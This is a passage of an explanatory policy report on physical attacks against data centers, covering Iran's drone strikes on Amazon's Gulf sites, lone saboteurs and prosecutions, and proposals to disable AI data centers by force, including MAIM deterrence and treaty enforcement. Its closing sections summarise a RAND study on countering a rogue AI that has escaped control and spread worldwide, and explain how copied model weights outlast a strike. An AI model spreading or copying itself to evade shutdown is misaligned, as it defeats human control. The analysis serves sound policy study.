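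Attackers are responsible only for effects that they could foresee, and operators rarely reveal whose systems a building holds. This secrecy protects a hospital's records from thieves, but it may also mean that an attacker doesn't consider harm to the hospital. Just Security concludes that there is too little public information to judge whether the Amazon strikes were proportionate.

A defending military that relies on commercial clouds must also do what is practicable to keep civilians out of danger. It could keep military data in its own buildings, as South Korea does, or at least away from servers that hold health and banking records. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon that allow this separation. The data has to be separated before a war, because a large cloud otherwise mixes its customers' work.

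Technology firms in conflict zones also face growing risks, from becoming targets to being liable for the consequences, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). A cloud company that accepts a military customer may change the legal position of every other customer in the building.

### What it took to disable the region

The service kept running after one strike disabled a data center, but it failed when a second zone went down within a day, before anyone had repaired the first. Availability zones protect well against a fire, a flood or a failed substation because such accidents seldom happen in two places at once, but an enemy with enough drones can disable two zones together. Ukraine's drones exposed the same weakness at Yandex in October.

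Yandex recovered much better than Amazon, probably because it had other large sites in the same country that could take over. All of Amazon's Bahrain zones were on one small island, and they suffered repeated damage. Amazon had far more capacity than Yandex, but it was in other countries, and customers had to choose to use it.

Physical damage from the strike, firefighters cutting the power, and water damage to some of the equipment all contributed to the first outage. A drone that starts a fire can therefore stop many more servers than it hits. Because the outage had several causes, nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the hardware was destroyed.

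The Rapid Support Forces needed control of central Khartoum to cut off service. Iran's drones did it in two days, at much less risk to its own side. But Iran had less to bargain with. A militia that holds a building can offer to restore service, whereas Iran could only promise not to strike again, and Amazon was meanwhile helping customers leave. The IRGC also could not read the data, use the servers or stop the same applications from running in Europe.

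It may have gained more from the fear the strikes caused. EnterpriseAM reports that insurance costs have risen sharply. It also quotes a consultant who ranked the Middle East ahead of Europe for growth at the start of the year but now prefers to wait and see. But construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued. In October, Oracle told The National that it had added a couple of sites in the previous six months (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

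### Proposals for protecting the sites

The UAE has considered putting data centers underground and defending them against drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Neither the government nor the companies seem to have published what this would cost. In Epoch AI's cost model, land, buildings and plant account for just under a third of a site's cost, so if building underground raised that part by half, the whole site would cost about 16 percent more. That may be worth paying to protect the chips, but an underground hall still needs electricity, cooling and network links. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in Gulf News' *Tech leaders call for united approach to power, security, architecture for AI* that all of these have to be protected from the start of the design.

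Air defense can cover an existing site. Gulf states intercepted many of the missiles and drones Iran fired this year, but they also have airports, refineries and cities to protect. Interceptors used to defend a data center are not available for those, which RUSI thinks is one of the burdens Iran meant to impose.

Another idea is to spread the computing out. The UAE is considering replacing its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus with a network of data centers across the country, EnterpriseAM writes, citing Reuters. If the campus were split into ten 500-megawatt sites, each would still cost about $19 billion by Epoch AI's model and remain a valuable target. Disabling one site would remove a tenth of the capacity instead of all of it, provided that each site had its own power and could work without the others. Separate sites are better suited to answering users' requests than to a training run that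 needs all of its chips at once.

Oracle now avoids saying where its Gulf sites are. This may help hide a few rooms in a shared building, but it cannot hide a gigawatt campus from satellites.

Copies abroad protect the data, and spare servers alongside them can keep the service running. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, told The National that customers are asking about "digital embassies", which let a government or company move its systems to another country while keeping them under the home country's control. Ukraine did something similar with its state registers in 2022. Banks and some other users would need their regulators' approval early, because by the second day of the strikes Amazon was trying to restore the tools that AWS customers used to copy their data out of the UAE.

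## Sabotage by individuals

People acting alone have rarely stopped a data center. They have far fewer resources than Iran, which had a state's supply of drones when it disabled Amazon's cloud in two countries. The FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, before he got near it. The bomb that exploded outside an AT&T building in Nashville on Christmas Day 2020 cut off phone and internet service in several states, but most of it was back within three days.

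### Seth Pendley's plan, 2021

On January 8, 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, a member of the public told the FBI about alarming posts on a web forum for militia groups. According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Charged With Intent to Attack Data Centers*, a confidential source gave the FBI the poster's email address, which led to Pendley, then 28. Later that month, Pendley told another source that he planned to attack a large technology company's data centers. At the end of March, the second source introduced him to an FBI employee posing as an explosives supplier. On April 8, the FBI employee gave Pendley devices that could not explode, and agents arrested him after he put them in his car.

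Prosecutors charged him with maliciously attempting to destroy a building with an explosive. He pleaded guilty on June 9 and faced five to 20 years in prison (Justice Department, *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers*). On October 1 a federal judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison (Justice Department, *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*).

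These accounts all come from the prosecution, though Pendley admitted the main facts in his plea. They show his intent more clearly than his ability. The FBI's source offered to help him get explosives, and the only ones he received were the FBI's fakes, so nobody knows how far he would have got alone.

Pendley believed that the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used the servers. He hoped an attack would provoke "the oligarchy" into a reaction that would turn Americans against what he saw as a dictatorship. He told the source that the attack could "kill off about 70% of the internet".

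The 70 percent figure was far too high. By Food & Water Watch's estimate of national capacity, an average new building has about 0.4 percent of the country's total and a smaller share of the world's. Capacity is a crude measure of how much of the internet relies on a building, and these numbers are more recent than the plot, but no plausible correction would bring the share close to 70 percent.

Cloud companies also plan for the loss of buildings, as Amazon's quick rerouting after the first strike in the UAE showed. Amazon runs much of the FBI's and CIA's computing, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Man charged with planning to bomb Amazon Web Services data center*, but it spreads that computing over several redundant facilities kept for government work. The agencies Pendley wanted to hurt were therefore among the customers best prepared to lose a site.

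An outage at a single building can seriously disrupt a customer with nothing running elsewhere, as the futures exchange CME found in 2025. The people inside Pendley's target would have been in the most danger, and the acting US attorney said that the person who reported his posts may have saved some of their lives.

### Nashville, December 25, 2020

Early on Christmas morning, residents of downtown Nashville called the police about gunfire. Officers heard a recorded message warning people to leave before an explosion. They were still clearing the area when the bomb went off. The bomber died in the blast, so nobody stood trial.

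AT&T used the building next to the explosion as a switching center, where its phone and data lines for the region met. The FirstNet Authority, the federal body responsible for a wireless network that AT&T runs for emergency services, reported that the building and its communications equipment withstood the blast. But the site had no grid power, and fire and water had disabled the generators. It ran on batteries through the morning and failed about six hours after the explosion.

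The outage extended far beyond the physical damage. Businesses, hospitals, government offices, Nashville's airport and many mobile users lost phone or data service. CISA's *Communications Dependencies Case Study* (2022), a review by the US agency for infrastructure security, describes failures of 911 emergency calling as far away as Kentucky and Alabama, and phone and internet outages as far as Atlanta, about 350 kilometers from Nashville.

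Counts of the affected 911 centers vary. CISA gives about 170, citing an unnamed source. WHYY's *Nashville bombing spotlights vulnerable voice, data networks* reports that the head of the National Emergency Number Association put the number with problems at roughly 100 in Tennessee alone. Tennessee's emergency communications board counted 66, but that figure may cover only the longer failures, since Urgent Communications' *Tennessee board reports Nashville bombing impact on 911, future plans* describes those centers as having extended outages.

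Some centers published other phone numbers on social media and the radio, and officials suggested that people who could not get through go to the nearest police or fire station. In the nearby town of Smyrna, calls were connecting that evening, but dispatchers could no longer see callers' names or locations. Nashville's police could still communicate because their radio system did not depend on AT&T. CISA's review does not estimate how many people failed to get help in time.

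Recovery came in stages:

- AT&T had a temporary mobile cell site working for emergency crews in Nashville within four hours of the batteries running out. Nearly all other users of their network had service again within 48 hours.
- Commercial phone and internet service was back within three days.
- The last 911 centers returned to normal by January 1, 2021, a week after the bombing. CISA's summary puts some of the 911 outages at more than a week.

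AT&T had repair staff and equipment on hand but could not use them at first, because police were treating the building as a crime scene and engineers had to judge it safe to enter. A fire then reignited and forced another evacuation. Route Fifty's *Communications board digs into Christmas bombing outage* (2021) reported that Tennessee's board concluded this delay was the main cause of the 911 outages, since it kept AT&T from reaching the building and restoring power before the batteries failed. AT&T afterwards asked officials to revise crime scene rules so that repairs to emergency communications could start sooner. Amazon later faced a similar wait after the fire in the UAE.

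Losing one building did much more harm in Nashville than it would in a modern cloud region. Many local agencies relied on AT&T alone for both emergency and ordinary calls, and much of that service passed through one site, much as Egypt's did through Cairo's Ramses exchange. CISA recommended using more than one provider and putting switches in different areas. Local hospitals with a second provider for their backup phones stayed connected.

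### Prosecutions in 2026

The prosecution closest to a completed attack on a data center concerns a utility site in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies several data centers. On June 21, 2026, an explosion and fire there did about $150,000 of damage, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). A grand jury has indicted a 23-year-old man, who was burned in the explosion, on charges that include arson, burglary, weapons misconduct and criminal damage. His trial is set for March 10, 2027. The utility reported no power outages, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say*. Police said in June that they did not know the motive, so the data centers may not have been the intended target.

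In April 2026 a 20-year-old Texan allegedly attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and tried to set fire to the company's offices. Nobody was hurt. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists charges of attempted destruction of property using explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. California prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder and one of attempted arson, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

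A week later, sheriff's deputies in California's Imperial County arrested a 22-year-old over alleged online threats against a data center developer. KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026) reported that the district attorney expected to charge him with online harassment and with making criminal threats, a felony. It also mentioned an Indiana councilmember whose front door was hit by 13 bullets and who found a note reading "No Data Centers".

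| Case | Charge | Effect on computing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia plot, 2021 | Malicious attempt to destroy a building with an explosive | None | 10-year sentence |
| Nashville, 2020 | None, since the bomber died | Phone, internet and 911 outages in several states | Service long since restored |
| Mesa, June 2026 | Arson, burglary, weapons misconduct and criminal damage, among others | No power outages reported | Trial due in March 2027 |
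| San Francisco, April 2026 | Attempted murder, attempted arson and federal explosives and firearm charges | None reported | Charged in April 2026 |
| Imperial County, April 2026 | Criminal threats and online harassment expected | None | Arrested in April 2026 |

Trespass and vandalism during protests are distinct from sabotage by individuals. In November 2026, Amsterdam police arrested 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing at a Microsoft data center construction site during a protest against the use of fossil fuels to power data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reported damage to the site, but said the organizers had meant the demonstration to be peaceful and that others appeared to have broken through the fences.

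Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* finds no single movement behind the violence. Most opposition to data centers is lawful and concerns electricity prices, water, noise and land. The article warns that treating all of it as extremism would put peaceful campaigners under suspicion and make it harder to spot the few people preparing an attack. That seems right on the present evidence, a handful of cases with little in common. The FBI has nevertheless increased its contact with data center operators about physical and digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*.

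### The criminal law

American prosecutors can punish an attack on a data center without a law specific to data centers. Pendley pleaded guilty under a law that protects buildings and covers attempts, which is how he could receive 10 years for a plan that damaged nothing. Destroying an energy facility is a separate federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to Lake Powell Life's *Charges Brought Against Shooter of Garkane Energy Substation*, which reports on a Utah man accused of causing an eight-hour blackout across most of two counties.

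Prosecutors can combine charges. The Justice Department's *Engineer Indicted for Bombing Energy Facilities in California* announced an indictment for both destroying energy facilities and using fire or explosives to commit a federal crime. States have their own laws against arson, burglary and criminal damage, and these can carry heavier penalties than federal charges if lives were at risk. The California charges over the attack on Altman's home carry 19 years to life.

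Britain's Computer Misuse Act allows a life sentence for attacks on critical national infrastructure, according to Prothom Alo's *British-Bangladeshi hacker, accomplice jailed over cyberattack that brought London to a standstill*. In July 2026 a court sentenced two young men to five and a half years each for hacking London's transport authority, which lost an estimated £39 million. Both had pleaded guilty, and the judge took their ages and medical conditions into account. Data centers have been part of Britain's critical national infrastructure since 2024, so someone who disabled one by hacking could presumably face a life sentence too. Physical sabotage falls under other laws.

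### No authority and no control

Police who seize a server need a legal basis, and a court can later decide whether they were right to take it. Even the emergency power that Sobel proposed in the UK would have been open to challenge afterwards. A saboteur doesn't have to justify the target to anyone before acting, so the owner and customers have no chance to argue that it is the wrong one. Pendley was mistaken about what his target did, and either the owner or the customers might have corrected him.

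Unlike the militia in Khartoum, a saboteur who damages a building from outside also gains nothing to bargain with, because they do not control the servers, the data or what happens next. They cannot choose which services fail either. The Nashville bombing, for example, cut off 911 service for some people in other states.

Keeping a site down is harder still, because the owner is legally entitled to reopen it after private sabotage, whereas the law kept CyberBunker closed after the police raid. Police guard the site, officials help with the repairs and the attacker goes to prison. AT&T tightened security at all its facilities nationwide after the bombing, so a second attack would have been harder.

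An operator that shuts down its own data center can move its workloads elsewhere first. The recorded warning in Nashville gave people nearby some time to leave, but it did not help 911 callers hundreds of kilometers away, whose call centers had no notice that their lines were about to fail. States that secretly sabotaged a data center would put the same kinds of people at risk, but unlike a lone attacker, they could try again.

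## Proposals to disable AI data centers by force

States have the means to keep attacking a data center until its owner gives up, and some people who fear advanced AI think governments should be ready to do so. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that countries enforce an international ban on advanced AI training, with airstrikes if necessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that rival powers would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects even without a ban, and that governments should turn those threats into a stable deterrent.

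### Yudkowsky's article

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, he wrote in Time magazine that this was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods improved. Militaries would get no exemption, and governments would track every AI chip sold.

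Yudkowsky wrote that if a country refused to join a ban agreed on by other governments and built a large cluster, those governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He proposed the strikes as a way for governments to enforce the ban, and did not call on individuals to attack anything.

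Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much danger one expects from AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods. On that view, even a nuclear war might be the lesser danger, since it would probably leave survivors. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or expects clear warning of it, would have much less reason to risk a nuclear war.

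### The treaty drafts

MIRI has since worked out what such a ban might contain. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustration by writers who describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives a fuller version. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while people keep access to today's safe applications.

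The coalition's members would not trust each other, so much of the agreement concerns inspection. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors could track the chips and check what they were computing. Colossus 2 has more than 90,000 times that much computing power. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, far fewer than the leading models of 2023 needed.

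If inspectors could not tell whether chips were doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. By contrast, the shutdown power that Alex Sobel proposed in the UK could be used only in an emergency.

Members would normally respond to a violation with trade restrictions and sanctions first. As a last resort they could sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or attack its data centers, even if the offender had never joined. They would have to limit the harm to civilians and could not use the attack as a pretext for taking territory.

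A treaty binds only the states that join it. Members could agree in advance to let others disable their data centers, but an attack on a country that stayed out would need another legal basis, such as self-defense or authorization from the UN Security Council. Inspectors would also find it hard to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work, a difficulty Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

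A coalition of great powers could probably enforce the ban against a small state. It would have far more trouble with the United States or China, which together have most of the world's AI computing power and could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is mainly about this rivalry. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that a state that had it alone might develop weapons no rival could withstand, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would sabotage the project before it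 succeeded. A government that expected this would have a reason not to race.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. The analogy is loose, because under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it is finished rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

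The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by covertly spoiling a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and then strike data centers or the power plants that supply them. The final step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

The paper makes a forecast and recommendations, but does not advocate attacks. It recommends that governments tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, build AI data centers away from cities, accept inspections, and avoid hardening their sites in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation.

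Critics dispute whether a lead in AI would be so dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, wrote in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one side total dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could become overwhelming once AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, which they call an intelligence recursion.

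Neither side has much reason to attack if Mazarr is right. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, deterrence works only if rivals can see the project, reach it and act in time, and if the state running it believes they would.

### Seeing the project

Satellite images can reveal a large AI data center but not what its chips are computing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute questions the common assumption that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer might hide a data center underground or spread its training over many sites.

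Even full access might not show how dangerous a model is. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and can make a model considerably more capable after its main training. In September 2026 OpenAI's staff were unsure whether to stop a run that had set off an alert, and a foreign intelligence service would probably know less.

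Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja propose AI-assisted ones, along with ways to verify where chips are. But MIRI finds the argument circular, because a state needs inspections to know when a threat is justified and needs a credible threat to obtain inspections. To break the circle, the state would have to threaten something other than the suspected project, such as unrelated industries, which is closer to blackmail than to self-defense.

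Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already have every reason to spy on rival AI programs and that security at most AI laboratories is lax. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. This is true, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work. Mazarr, who wrote an earlier critique with two RAND colleagues, fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and states that cannot see rival programs clearly may attack on suspicion.

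### Reaching it

Hendrycks and Khoja describe frontier AI as an easy target because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites confirm that a state can disable commercial data centers, though these sites were close to Iran and in countries with few data centers.

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Even Colossus 2 has only about 8 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks, so destroying it would leave most of the industry running.

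Stopping one training run takes fewer attacks, but it may not stop the project. MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI development without ending it, because a developer that finds its run damaged can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. In tabletop exercises described by MIRI, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI cautions that it has seen only a limited number of these games.

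Developers can also make their sites harder to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to reach SL5, the highest level of RAND's security scale. But weaker security would also make the model weights easier to steal, and a strike on the original site would not destroy a stolen copy.

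Other RAND researchers want the opposite. Mazarr would have the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could disable it in a first strike, and have both powers pledge not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think a secretive, heavily defended race would cause panic. Both sides are trying to calm a frightened government, but they disagree about whether it would be more reassured by knowing that it could stop its rival or that its rival could not stop it.

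### Acting in time

Hendrycks and Khoja say the time to act is when a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation without people. They say most projections allow months to years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to disrupt the work. MIRI finds it plausible that this recursive development would move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond.

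It may also have no clear beginning, because AI systems take over research gradually and a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit lies. Delaney's example is Russian aircraft near NATO countries, where uncertainty about what would get a plane shot down probably restrains Russia. But both comparisons involve events that are easy to see, such as a blackout or a fighter jet in the wrong airspace. In AI research, a government might cross the line without realizing it, or its rival might wrongly think it had.

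A short window for action also makes gradual escalation harder. Starting with small attacks gives the other side time to back down, but a state that thinks it has only weeks will be tempted to begin with missiles. MIRI would set the threshold for action much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. These are easier to monitor, and an earlier threshold would leave more time to respond, but it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

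### Being believed

A threat deters a country only if its leaders think their rival would carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document that allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and Washington might count on that. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences.

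Hendrycks and Khoja expect small attacks to make the larger threat believable. They also argue that norms change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Norms about data centers already shifted in 2026, when Russia, Ukraine and Iran openly attacked them. But all three were at war, so none of these attacks was an attempt to halt a rival's AI program in peacetime.

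Even a credible threat may not persuade a state to give up its AI program. The earlier RAND critique, by Iskander Rehman and colleagues, argued that the state loses the program whether it abandons it or waits for someone to destroy it, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the race, push states toward less dangerous methods and make them spend money on defenses. A state that refused inspections and fortified its data centers would also reveal its intentions. This makes MAIM useful for gaining time, though not for preventing the race.

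In December 2025 Delaney put the chance that MAIM would delay American AI by at least six months at about 25 percent. The estimate multiplies a 70 percent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave China nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China then attacks well enough to cause that delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. These inputs are personal judgments, and Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker even though private companies make many of the American decisions.

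### RAND's options against a rogue AI

Deterrence is meant to work before anyone builds a dangerous AI. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, asks what a government could do afterwards, if an AI had escaped human control, was spreading around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer considered only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He examined three:

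- Nuclear explosions in space would create electromagnetic pulses that might damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can be sure how much computing equipment would fail, because buildings and modern electronics have varying degrees of protection. The pulses could cripple power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might take them for an attack and retaliate.
- Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. But the network has many alternative routes and operators in many countries, so a complete shutdown is unlikely, and even a partial one would severely disrupt essential services. It would also contain the AI without removing it from the machines it already occupied.
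- Specialized AI programs could hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thinks these relatively more likely to work than the other two, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them as well.

Vermeer left out strikes on data centers and power supplies because, on a first look, they seemed hard to carry out worldwide. But he writes that if authorities could identify specific targets, cutting the power to a group of data centers would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

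He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide. He says governments should above all prevent such a crisis, but should also plan and coordinate their responses in advance. He calls the analysis preliminary and suggests that other researchers study strikes on key infrastructure in more depth.

### Copies of the weights

An AI model can outlast the data center that trained it because its weights are a file that can be copied elsewhere. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes at full speed, and somewhat longer in practice. A model in public use normally runs at several sites already, so a strike on one building would almost certainly miss some copies.

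A copy of a model needs chips to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, and 16, the number in two ordinary AI servers, leave a little memory for running it. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would start at clusters of this size. A model on 16 chips could do only a tiny fraction of the work it could do on 100,000, so destroying large data centers would greatly reduce, but not eliminate, what a finished AI could accomplish.

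Training a model requires far more chips than running a single copy of it. If a strike destroyed the training cluster, the developer would need another cluster to resume from a saved checkpoint, and a smaller one would take longer. Force is therefore most effective during training, when outsiders also know least about whether the model will be dangerous.

Stealing a model's weights helps the weaker state catch up, but it also puts the model in a second country's data centers, so anyone who later needed to shut it down would have to persuade or attack two governments. In the discussion below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts theft as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between two states.

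The treaty drafts deal with copied model weights better than a strike can, because inspectors would track advanced chips, which are hard to hide in large numbers, rather than weights, which are easy to hide. This approach would be less effective if developers found ways to do the same work with fewer chips, or if many chips went unregistered. A country that refused inspections could keep both a copy of the weights and the chips to run it, and treaty members would then have to decide whether to carry out the airstrike that Yudkowsky proposed.
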